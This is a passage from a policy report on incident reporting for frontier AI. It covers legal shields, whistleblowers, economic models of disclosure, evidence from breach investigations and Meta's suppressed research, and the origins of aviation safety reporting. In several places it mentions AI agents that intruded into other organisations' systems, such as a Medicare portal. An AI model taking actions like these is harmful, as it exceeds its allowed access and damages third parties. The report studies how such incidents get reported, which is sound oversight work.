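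Legislators could therefore win support for a wider mandate by promising that prosecutors and plaintiffs could not use the extra reports as evidence. Nobody knows whether that would have satisfied the trade groups in 2025, and it may no longer be necessary. OpenAI's leadership opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wants its successor, SB 53, strengthened. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order emergency shutdowns. These are not yet law, and the industry could still weaken them.

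### Labs that stay silent

A reporting mandate deters a lab from hiding an incident only if the lab thinks it might be caught. Suppose a lab with $500 million in annual revenue puts that chance at 10 percent. Under SB 53, its expected penalty for hiding one incident is at most $100,000, which it earns in less than two hours. Even if discovery were certain, the maximum fine of $1 million would be 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same lab would be $15 million, for an expected penalty of $1.5 million.

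Offering relief from penalties does not solve this, because relief is worth no more to a lab than the penalty it expects to pay. Protection from lawsuits could be worth far more, since damages can be much larger than fines, but a lab that expects an incident to stay secret does not expect to be sued over it. Mandatory reporting and offers of protection therefore both work better when labs that stay silent risk being found out.

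Several measures would make it riskier for a lab to leave an incident unreported. GovAI wants rules requiring labs to preserve certain data, and more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, which would help a victim trace an intrusion to a lab. Illinois's audits might find unreported incidents, although an auditor who checks only whether a lab follows its own procedures could easily miss them. California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two bills that set up a registry of AI auditors and a framework for organizations that verify AI safety.

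Employees may be the best source of information about incidents, because they can know about one that left no trace outside the company. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger, but its sponsors removed protection for contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the $10,000 penalty for violating these protections meagre for companies of this size. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

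### What happens after a report

Other labs might learn little even if companies fully complied with SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but the Institute for Law & AI finds that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless somebody has broken the law. The annual summary may not help much either, because so few companies develop frontier models that a description vague enough to hide the lab's identity may also hide what went wrong. The EU doesn't require an independent investigation, and GovAI points out that it doesn't require labs to routinely share the lessons with one another either.

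These gaps undermine the purpose of SB 53 as some of its supporters understand it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government checks their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and to build up the state's capacity to evaluate models. The government can check little when a lab sends only a few sentences and nobody is assigned to investigate further.

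Better-drafted laws could fix most of this. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, plans to fix the failures, and follow-up to make sure labs carry them out. A law could also let the regulator choose what to investigate, instead of leaving the scope to the lab, as happened in the Hugging Face case.

An investigator can demand logs and messages, but a law can't easily make an engineer explain frankly why a warning seemed unimportant at the time, especially if the answer could become evidence of negligence. Offering legal protection can add the most to a reporting mandate by encouraging such frank explanations. Six of GovAI's seven recommendations would impose or extend duties, and the seventh is to pilot safe harbors that encourage "candid, early reporting".

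### Industry's objections

Critics of SB 1047 called the risks hypothetical, and some in Silicon Valley called them science fiction. The incidents of 2026 showed that autonomous hacking is a real risk, but they didn't show the same for mass-casualty events. Critics also objected that AI regulation belongs at the federal level, and Ro Khanna, one of eight members of Congress from California who opposed SB 1047, still thinks so. But Congress hasn't passed a law to regulate AI in this way, and all three states let labs comply through a designated federal standard if a substantially equivalent one appears. The states' laws are also similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a de facto national standard.

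Labs also worry about exposing trade secrets and security weaknesses. SB 53 already keeps incident reports confidential and lets labs redact the safety documents they must publish, if they explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, emphasizes getting "actionable information to the right sets of actors". Mandatory confidential reporting could also do that if whoever receives the reports passes the information on.

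A wide mandate could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Legislators could reduce the burden by asking for a short notice of each near miss and reserving full investigations for serious cases. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recommends infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. It also recommends common standards for describing incidents, so that reports are easier to compare.

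A more troubling objection is that mandates can discourage labs from looking for problems. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. California's 15-day reporting period begins only when a developer discovers an incident, so it never begins for incidents a lab misses because it doesn't review its old training runs. Rules on preserving data would at least keep the evidence available, but it is difficult to specify in law how hard a lab must search. No US incident reporting law required the review that found the Medicare intrusion.

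## How fear of lawsuits changes what firms record and share

Protecting labs from lawsuits will get them to publish more safety findings only if fear of lawsuits is part of why they withhold them. There is little evidence on this from the labs themselves, but there is more from cybersecurity and social media. Researchers have interviewed the lawyers who run investigations of cyberattacks, and whistleblowers and lawsuits have exposed how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, handled research on harm to its users.

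### Investigations of cyberattacks

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They found that a hacked company often calls a law firm first, sometimes because the emergency number on its insurance policy leads to one. The law firm then hires the technical investigators so that it can later argue that their work was part of its legal advice and therefore privileged.

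None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Several lawyers blamed this on a 2020 ruling that made the bank Capital One hand over an investigator's report on its breach. One said that about three-quarters of cases produced a written report before the ruling and no more than a quarter did afterwards.

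When investigators do write a report, lawyers shape it. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs", and a former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days over whether to call a server vulnerable. Lawyers particularly dislike written recommendations. If a client adopts three of nine recommendations and one of the other six would have stopped a later breach, the list becomes evidence of negligence.

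Lawyers also restrict who learns the findings. Most limited important discussions to a few decision-makers at the client, and the technical staff who knew the systems best often had to leave calls after answering questions. Insurers almost never received anything in writing. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them take photos. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers covering AI encourage or require forensic reports before settling major claims. Cyber insurers mostly haven't insisted on such reports, partly because they also pay if a plaintiff obtains the report and wins.

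The lawyers were most willing to commission a report when the client's security had been good, and least willing when it had been terrible. The worst failures therefore tend to be the least documented, and the company's own engineers, like everyone else, may not learn from them. Some investigators said that IT departments struggled to get money for repairs without a document to show their managers.

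Courts seldom protect routine security audits done before a breach from discovery. Most interviewees still thought that firms kept commissioning them, because the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers did tone down alarming findings, and one told investigators to leave a damning assessment in draft. If AI labs behave like these firms, legal protection would improve their incident reviews more than their routine evaluations.

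Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They did not speak to companies' in-house lawyers, and many of their interviewees had a commercial stake. Investigators sell the reports that lawyers suppress, and breach lawyers keep control of investigations by stressing privilege. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and the researchers suspect that some law firms overstate the danger of being sued to protect their business. Such a firm might keep advising silence even after legislators had removed much of the risk.

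### Meta's research on young users

In 2021, former Meta employee Frances Haugen leaked internal research showing that Instagram could damage teenage girls' mental health. Six weeks later, Meta changed its policies on researching sensitive topics, including children and harassment, according to *Meta suppressed children’s safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, which describes documents that current and former employees gave to Congress. Among other things, Meta suggested that researchers involve lawyers in their work.

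Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an email that year that recent events had made him consider changing the company's approach to research on social issues. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research* reports that the options included centralizing sensitive studies, outsourcing them and disbanding some teams, and that Meta favored centralizing. A leak and the bad press that followed prompted these discussions, so lawsuits may not have been the main worry.

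The most detailed account of what changed comes from Jason Sattizahn, who studied virtual reality users at Meta. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), his written answers to senators, he described lawyers reviewing sensitive research at every stage. They rejected some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, ruled out certain analyses and decided which colleagues could see the results. After Haugen's leak, they edited the results of nearly every report he produced. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he added that Meta locked down internal discussion groups, which made it nearly impossible for teams to share data.

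Meta denied that its lawyers edit results and called the allegations "a few examples stitched together", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division since early 2022, on issues such as youth safety. Sattizahn replied that the whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies under the restrictions they were complaining about. The number of studies is weak evidence either way, because a lawyer can approve a study after removing the questions most likely to produce a damaging answer.

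The two sides also disagree about why Meta erased data on the sexual harm of a child. Meta said privacy law requires it to delete information collected without a parent's consent from children under 13. Sattizahn said the researchers had interviewed the child's mother, with her consent, and had collected nothing that identified the child.

Six researchers gave sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, which is stronger evidence than one person's memory. But they had clashed with Meta's lawyers, and colleagues with fewer complaints had less reason to come forward. Legal caution probably curtailed some research, at least on virtual reality, but their account can't show how much research Meta's other teams lost.

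An earlier episode is harder to interpret. In a 2020 study, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. US school districts suing Meta allege that it then shut down the research, called Project Mercury, instead of publishing the findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta said it stopped because the study's method was flawed. The company's documents record disappointment at the result, but Meta could have been disappointed because it feared lawsuits, bad publicity or losing users.

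### Findings that lawsuits made public

The main argument against protecting firms from lawsuits is that litigation can expose a finding even when the firm doesn't want to share it. For example, the public knows about Project Mercury because the school districts used discovery to obtain Meta's documents.

Plaintiffs have made heavy use of Meta's research. At a New Mexico trial over the attorney general's claim that Meta broke consumer protection law, jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Zuckerberg answered questions about what the company knew from its studies of young users (Lee, 2026). He played down the significance of many of the documents, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*. Meta lost the case on 24 March 2026. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams,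 *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta has appealed that verdict.

In August, a group of states opened a federal trial by accusing Meta of hiding research. They cited a document that described teenagers as "hooked", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Private suits continued, and in October, midway through another trial, Meta settled with a teenager.

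Jurors and negotiators also had other evidence, so nobody can say how much of that money Meta owes because of its own research. But a lawyer advising another company could reasonably conclude that a firm that never studied its users would have given plaintiffs less evidence.

Discovery is also slow. The public learned of Project Mercury five years after the study, and an AI lab would replace its models many times in that period. The documents that emerge are also incomplete. POLITICO's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs* (2025) noted that many documents cited in one filing remained sealed, while others were redacted or were only snippets of longer conversations. Plaintiffs choose the most damaging passages, so their filings are better evidence of what Meta's staff wrote on particular occasions than of how the company usually treated research.

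The settlement with the states could make information from Meta available more regularly. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents, and Meta will share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The public will see a summary of the auditor's findings. However, JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor can see only relevant nonprivileged material, so Meta still has a reason to keep lawyers involved in sensitive research.

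Suppose the law in 2020 had offered Meta use protection for any finding it published. To qualify, Meta would have had to publish Project Mercury. Parents and school districts would have learned of the result five years earlier, but would have needed other evidence to win in court. That might have been a good trade for the public. Meta might still have refused to publish, since the finding could have driven away users and advertisers even if nobody sued.

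### Legal doctrines that protect candid reviews

US law already gives firms some protection for examining their own failures, but none of the main doctrines does much to encourage disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Publishing a privileged document usually forfeits the protection, and courts disagree about whether showing it to a regulator also lets private plaintiffs demand it. A lab that shares such a document with a regulator therefore risks having to give it to people who sue the lab.

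A second doctrine, the self-critical analysis privilege, would protect honest internal reviews whether or not a lawyer took part. It began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* in 1970, a malpractice case over a patient's death. The plaintiff wanted the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff had reviewed the care they gave. A federal court in Washington, D.C., refused to order their release, reasoning that doctors would not criticize one another frankly if their remarks could be used in a malpractice suit.

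Most courts have since declined to apply the privilege or have applied it only narrowly. In 1990, the Supreme Court refused to create a similar one for universities' tenure reviews, partly because Congress had considered the competing interests and not provided one. Two years later, in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises*, an appeals court refused to let a shipping company withhold its routine safety reviews from an injured crew member. The court thought companies would carry out such reviews anyway, because preventing accidents also prevents lawsuits. Congress later created a privilege for certain hospital safety reports.

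The *Dowling* court's reasoning fits what Schwarcz and colleagues heard about security testing before a breach. It fits reviews after an incident much less well, because the harm has already happened and a lawsuit may be coming. The reasoning also assumes that the firm wants to fix what it finds. A company gains from finding a security flaw but may gain nothing from learning that its most popular product makes people unhappy. Similarly, a lab has a stronger commercial reason to test whether its model can be hijacked than to study whether users become too dependent on it.

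Reviving the *Bredice* privilege would not by itself get findings published, because courts that have recognized it have generally required the firm to keep the review confidential.

The third doctrine is Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which covers repairs and other measures taken after an injury that would have made it less likely. A plaintiff can't use them to prove negligence or a defective product, though a court may admit them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. If somebody had been hurt because Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off, the plaintiff couldn't use the company's decision to switch them on to prove negligence. The rule might not cover the company's analysis of why the filters were off, or any recommendation the company had rejected.

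Schwarcz and colleagues propose to fill these gaps with a privilege for incident response that a firm would keep even after sharing its report with insurers, regulators or business partners. They would pair it with a duty to disclose standardized information about serious breaches, or to preserve raw evidence such as server logs for plaintiffs. The privilege would not cover testing before a breach, where they found that the current rules do little harm. If the same approach were applied to AI, plaintiffs would get the transcripts of what an agent did but not the engineers' candid discussion of why nobody stopped it. The interviews are stronger evidence of the problem than of the proposed solution, which nobody has tried in this form.

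### Lawsuits against AI labs

Families have begun to sue AI companies over deaths, and their lawyers have used the companies' safety work against them. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that its monitoring had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm but had not stopped the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death.

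The two allegations give a lab's lawyers conflicting incentives. The first relies on flagged messages, evidence that a company without monitoring would never have created, so it seems to penalize OpenAI for monitoring. But a lawyer who advised cutting back on tests to avoid creating evidence would make the second allegation, that testing was rushed, easier to prove.

Little public evidence so far suggests that lawsuits against AI labs have made them test less or edit their results. That isn't very reassuring, because it took a leak, several whistleblowers and years of discovery to reveal how Meta treated its research. The suits against AI labs are newer, so discovery has had less time to reveal anything similar.

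## Economic models and laboratory experiments on disclosure

A firm with good safety results has an obvious reason to publish them. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that firms with poor results should publish too, even without a law or a reward, because customers will think badly of a firm that stays silent. If their argument held for AI labs, labs would not need legal protection to publish. Later models explain why firms stay silent anyway, and legal protection would remove only some of those reasons.

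### Why every firm but the worst should disclose

Suppose every lab has tested its model and knows its safety score, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (the worst) to 1. Labs can publish their scores or say nothing, but they can't fake a score. Customers pay more for a model they believe is safer.

If models' safety scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and no lab published its score, customers would assume that each model was average, at 0.5. A lab that scored above 0.5 would gain by publishing. The labs that stayed silent would then all score between 0 and 0.5, and customers who realized this would lower their estimate to 0.25. Labs between 0.25 and 0.5 would then gain by publishing, the estimate for the rest would fall to 0.125, and so on until only a lab with a score of 0 had nothing to gain. Economists call this process unraveling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981)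 applied the same logic to a salesman whose buyers assume that anything he withholds about a product is unfavorable.

Unraveling has not happened in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations, but that much of this remains undisclosed. At least one of the assumptions behind unraveling must therefore be false for labs.

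### Why firms stay silent

One assumption is that publishing costs nothing. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a modest cost stops the unraveling partway. Suppose publishing costs a lab the equivalent of 0.1 off its score, and labs stay silent if they score below *t*. Customers estimate a silent lab's score at *t*/2, the average of everything below *t*. A lab scoring exactly *t* gets *t* − 0.1 if it publishes and *t*/2 if it doesn't. These are equal when *t* is 0.2, so the worst fifth of results stay hidden. Halving the cost would halve that share, which is the basic economic case for a legal shield. The case may be stronger for AI labs than this example suggests, because Verrecchia's cost is the same for every result, while legal exposure is greatest for the worst ones.

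Another assumption is that outsiders know the firm has something to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change a firm's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, a firm may have no information, and outsiders can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has no information or is withholding it. A lab that withholds a bad result can therefore look like one that never ran the test.

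The size of this effect is easy to work out for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let *p* be the chance that a lab has tested, and let *t* again be the score below which a tested lab stays silent. The silent labs include:

- untested labs, a share 1 − *p* of all labs, with an average score of 1/2
- tested labs with scores below *t*, a share *pt* of all labs, with an average score of *t*/2

Outsiders' estimate for a silent lab is the weighted average of the two:

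[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

A lab scoring exactly *t* must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this estimate must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives

*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

and the positive solution is

*t* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ [1 + √(1 − *p*)]

If the chance that a lab has tested is one half, √(1 − *p*) is 0.707 and *t* is 0.707/1.707, or about 0.41. If the chance is nine tenths, *t* is 0.316/1.316, or about 0.24, so a lab can hide roughly the worst quarter of possible results even when outsiders are almost sure that it has tested.

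At first, more testing increases the share of all labs that are hiding a result, *pt*. This share rises from 21 percent when half of labs test to a peak of 25 percent, and is still 22 percent when nine tenths test. It falls quickly only when testing is nearly universal. More testing also makes it more likely that a silent lab is hiding a result. When half of labs test, 29 percent of the silent ones are hiding a result, compared with 68 percent when nine tenths test.

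Dye's model includes no legal risk or expense from publishing, so a legal shield would not bring out any of these results. Letting outsiders know whether a lab has tested would help. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, shows that the cutoff below which a firm hides its news falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has information. A rule requiring labs to announce each safety test before running it would have this effect without requiring them to publish any results.

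The unraveling argument also assumes that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another, the receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Their stated beliefs matched their actions, so they had misjudged the senders and were not simply careless. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld.

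A few trusting customers can make it worthwhile for labs to hide bad results. Suppose every lab has tested, publishing is free, and results are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A fifth of customers treat a silent lab as average, while the rest correctly infer that its result is below the threshold *t* at which labs start to publish. If a silent lab earns the average of what its customers would pay, *t* must equal 0.2 × 0.5 plus 0.8 × *t*/2, which makes it one sixth. Labs therefore hide the worst sixth of results. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which a small fraction of naively optimistic consumers raises the profits of both safer and less safe products and weakens the incentive to disclose.

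The mistake in the experiment depended on receivers not getting repeated feedback. AI customers rarely get such feedback, since they seldom learn what a silent lab knew. The experiment is better evidence about the general public than about regulators and insurers, who deal with withheld information professionally and may be more suspicious than the participants were.

### Disclosure duties and the incentive to test

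If labs hide bad results, a government could require them to publish everything they find, but they might then investigate less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Such firms gain less from testing when disclosure is mandatory, because they can no longer publish good results and withhold bad ones.

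To see why, suppose again that scores are evenly spread, half of labs test, and a lab's revenue is proportional to the score that customers expect. If silence is legal, a lab that doesn't test earns 0.41. A lab that tests can hide a score below 0.41 and still earn 0.41, or publish a higher score and earn that, so it earns 0.59 on average. Testing is therefore worth about 0.17. If the law makes labs publish every result, and customers can trust that a silent lab hasn't tested, an untested lab earns 0.5 and a tested lab earns 0.5 on average, so testing is worth nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, testing keeps some value under mandatory disclosure because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price, but it is still worth less than under voluntary disclosure.

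They conclude that either rule can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition for when each is better. The advantage they identify for voluntary disclosure is that more firms test and then publish good results. A disclosure bargain is supposed to get labs to disclose bad results, so their model gives little support for letting labs keep incidents and failed tests to themselves.

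In an earlier model, Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that the additional investigation under voluntary disclosure can be wasteful, because some information only helps its owner get a better price and has no value to anyone else. Shavell concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation and that sellers should have to disclose. He made an exception for buyers, who may not find it worthwhile to look for useful information if they have to disclose it. Labs are mostly sellers, so this model supports requiring them to disclose.

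Shavell assumed that before anyone investigates, the seller knows no more than the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, dropped that assumption. Their example is a homeowner who, after ten years in a house, suspects that there is water under the foundations. If she must disclose a surveyor's findings, she may not hire one, because buyers who see no survey will assume the house is ordinary. The owners with the most reason to investigate are therefore the least likely to do so. A lab that already suspects a safety problem in its model has the same incentive not to investigate.

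If the homeowner were allowed to stay silent, she would hide the water if she found it, so voluntary disclosure isn't obviously better. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, mandatory disclosure works better. Voluntary disclosure can do better if the seller can fix the problem before selling, as a lab often can by retraining a model or adding a filter. As a compromise, they also suggest letting the seller keep quiet until the contract is signed, then requiring her to reveal what she knew. This encourages more investigation than immediate disclosure does, and still informs the buyer in time for repairs. An AI version might let a lab wait some months after releasing a model to publish its test results, although anyone the model harmed in the meantime would have had no warning.

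Governments could avoid this problem by making firms test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would be best if regulators could perfectly control what firms investigate, but they note that regulators know too little to do this. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. AI regulators have a harder job because models change quickly, and many of the incidents in 2026 were of kinds that no required test covered.

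The testing problem also seems smaller in practice than in these models, where firms test only to influence customers. The interviews about security audits suggested that firms keep testing for faults that would hurt them, so the problem is more worrying for tests whose results would matter mainly to outsiders.

### A lab's choice in numbers

Suppose a lab discovers that one of its agents broke into another company's system, and nobody outside the lab knows. If the lab discloses this, it expects to lose 30 from legal exposure and 15 from reduced competitive advantage, and to gain 5 from a reputation for honesty. If it hides the incident, there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will find out, in which case it would lose 100.

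| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal protection, 20% chance of discovery | 30 + 15 − 5 = 40 | 20 | Hide |
| Full legal protection, 20% chance of discovery | 15 − 5 = 10 | 20 | Disclose |
| Full legal protection, 5% chance of discovery | 15 − 5 = 10 | 5 | Hide |

With these costs, legal protection changes the lab's decision only if the chance of discovery is between 10 and 40 percent. Below 10 percent, the lab hides the incident even with full protection. Above 40 percent, it would disclose without protection, so if protection is offered, the public gives up its legal claims and learns nothing new. A government that wants to offer protection therefore needs a way to catch labs that stay silent. Field evidence from other industries also suggests that enforcement drives self-reporting.

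The lab also doesn't need full protection to make disclosure worthwhile. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that an authority can get people to report their own harmful acts by charging them slightly less than the penalty they would expect if they stayed silent. If silence carries a 20 percent chance of a fine of 100, the expected fine is 20, so a certain fine of 19 is enough to make reporting worthwhile. Deterrence barely weakens because the expected penalty for breaking the rules is almost the same as before. The authority saves the expense of detecting people who report, and those people avoid the risk of a much larger fine.

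This answers only part of the worry that a shield would make labs careless. Suppose the lab could have spent 4 on a precaution that cut the chance of the break-in from 50 percent to 20 percent. Without a shield, a break-in costs the lab 20, so the precaution saves it 6 on average (30 percent of 20) and the lab buys it. With full protection, a break-in costs the lab only 10, so the precaution saves it 3 and the lab doesn't buy it. The shield gets the lab to disclose its finding but also makes the break-in more likely.

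A partial shield can avoid this. If the law cut the legal exposure from 30 to 9, disclosing would cost the lab 19. The lab would still disclose, and it would still buy the precaution because doing so would save it 5.7. A government could get the same result by removing the whole legal cost but making the lab pay for a repair costing 9 that it would otherwise have skipped. The safe harbor that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes similarly requires the firm to correct the violation. Even with full protection, the lab would still take some care if the incident itself hurt it, for example by disrupting its own systems.

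The right amount of legal protection is hard to set. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the enforcement authority needs a good estimate of its chance of catching a firm that stays silent, and nobody has one for AI incidents. If the lab thinks the chance of discovery is 5 percent, no reduction in legal exposure is enough, and the government would also have to pay it more than 5. If the chance is really 35 percent, hiding costs 35, and cutting the exposure to 9 gives away more than necessary. Their case for leniency also does not depend on anyone else learning from the report. If a report would let ten other labs fix the same fault, it might be worth accepting slightly less care from labs to get that report.

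### Warnings that rivals can use

Formal models of disclosure by AI developers are still rare. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for instance, models how much developers spend on safety when they sell to competing firms, but not what they publish. The model closest to a disclosure bargain is in Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), which covers how a warning can put the developer that issues it at a competitive disadvantage.

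In Ding's model, a lab finds proof that its AI system has a dangerous capability. If the lab publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced systems, so a rival also learns that the lab may be ahead. The rival may then speed up its research, which makes an accident more likely. The labs with the largest leads have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings most often.

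Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's warning in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding concedes that no one can tell from the public record whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that labs respond to news of each other's progress. OpenAI has said it started work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

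In this model, labs' warnings always reduce accident risk if the labs get no outside reward for them. An accident would hurt the lab too, so it warns only when the warning's safety benefit outweighs the danger of a faster race. A reward removes that safeguard because the lab may then warn to get the reward. Ding lists safe harbors among the rewards that could have this effect.

The table gives Ding's numerical example. The reward is in the same units as the lab's cost of preparing a report, which ranges from 0 to 12. Without warnings, the chance of an accident would be 3.6 percent.

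| Reward for warning | Chance that a rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 (the safest reward) | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

A moderate reward for warning others makes the world safer than no reward, but a large one makes it more dangerous than if labs could not warn anyone. Counting warnings would not reveal this danger, because their number keeps rising as the reward grows. If an accident would badly harm the lab itself, the safest reward can be zero.

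The biggest improvement comes from adding a confidential channel, through which a lab can warn some defenders without its rival finding out. In the example, this channel provides only two thirds as much protection as a public warning but earns the lab the same reward. About a third of the advanced labs that report choose it, so the rival has less reason to react to the remaining public warnings, and more labs of both kinds report. The result depends on the channel not leaking, which is hard to ensure when the defenders may include a rival's customers or partners.

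Ding's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how large these effects would be in practice. But the mechanism fits Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's evidence, and a confidential channel might at least get such evidence to a regulator.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes the legal fear that a shield is meant to relieve. Polinsky and Shavell consider negligence, but they assume that courts set the standard of care correctly and that every firm meets it. In their model no firm is found liable, so a candid memo can never hurt a firm. The lawyers who told investigators not to write reports worried that courts would make mistakes and judge with hindsight, which the model rules out. The 30 for legal exposure in the worked example is invented too, and nobody has measured the real figure for a lab.

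Most of the economic models also rely on customers to punish firms that stay silent. That works for a drug or a car, where the person at risk is often the buyer. But an AI model can also put people at risk who never chose to buy it. Services Australia, for example, was not a customer for the OpenAI agent that entered its Medicare portal. A lab's customers may care little about harm to strangers. If so, they will not pay less for an AI model from a silent lab, and unraveling never starts.

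The economic models assume that a lab's findings are clear and true, and that the lab chooses only whether to disclose them. Real findings are often uncertain, and early ones can be wrong, as OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack was. Labs would make more mistaken reports under a bargain that rewarded speed, and would report less often and later if it penalized errors.

The chance of discovery can also change, although the worked example holds it fixed. A lab can lower it by keeping fewer logs, and an employee can raise it by talking to a journalist. Disclosing one incident may lead a regulator to ask about others, so a lab with several secrets has more to lose from revealing any of them than a lab with only one. Protection that covered only the disclosed incident would do little for such a lab.

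## Aviation safety reporting

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood how low it could safely fly and descended toward a mountain in Virginia. The crew could see the mountain and corrected the mistake. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's aviation safety newsletter, *CALLBACK*, no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines. *Early Warning* recounts that six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in cloud and hit the mountain. All 92 people aboard died.

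The crash led the US government to offer aviation workers a deal that has now run for 50 years. People who report their own mistakes to NASA can escape penalties for them. Early in the program, the government changed who held the reports at one point and the protection at another, which gives some idea of how much each mattered.

### Why NASA holds the reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces US aviation rules, had offered protection before. In 1968 it began collecting reports of near collisions in the air and promised immunity to those who filed them. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, says that the FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the agency abandoned the effort. Many in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they supplied.

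The FAA tried again in spring 1975. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would not discipline anyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days. The offer excluded accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and willful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA itself, which promised anonymity only on written request and only as far as the law allowed. Most aviation organizations opposed the program.

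The FAA then asked NASA to receive and analyze the reports. NASA studied human error in flying and had no power to punish pilots. The main aviation organizations agreed to recommend the new system to their members after the FAA made small changes, such as keeping the names of airlines out of the database. The system opened in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

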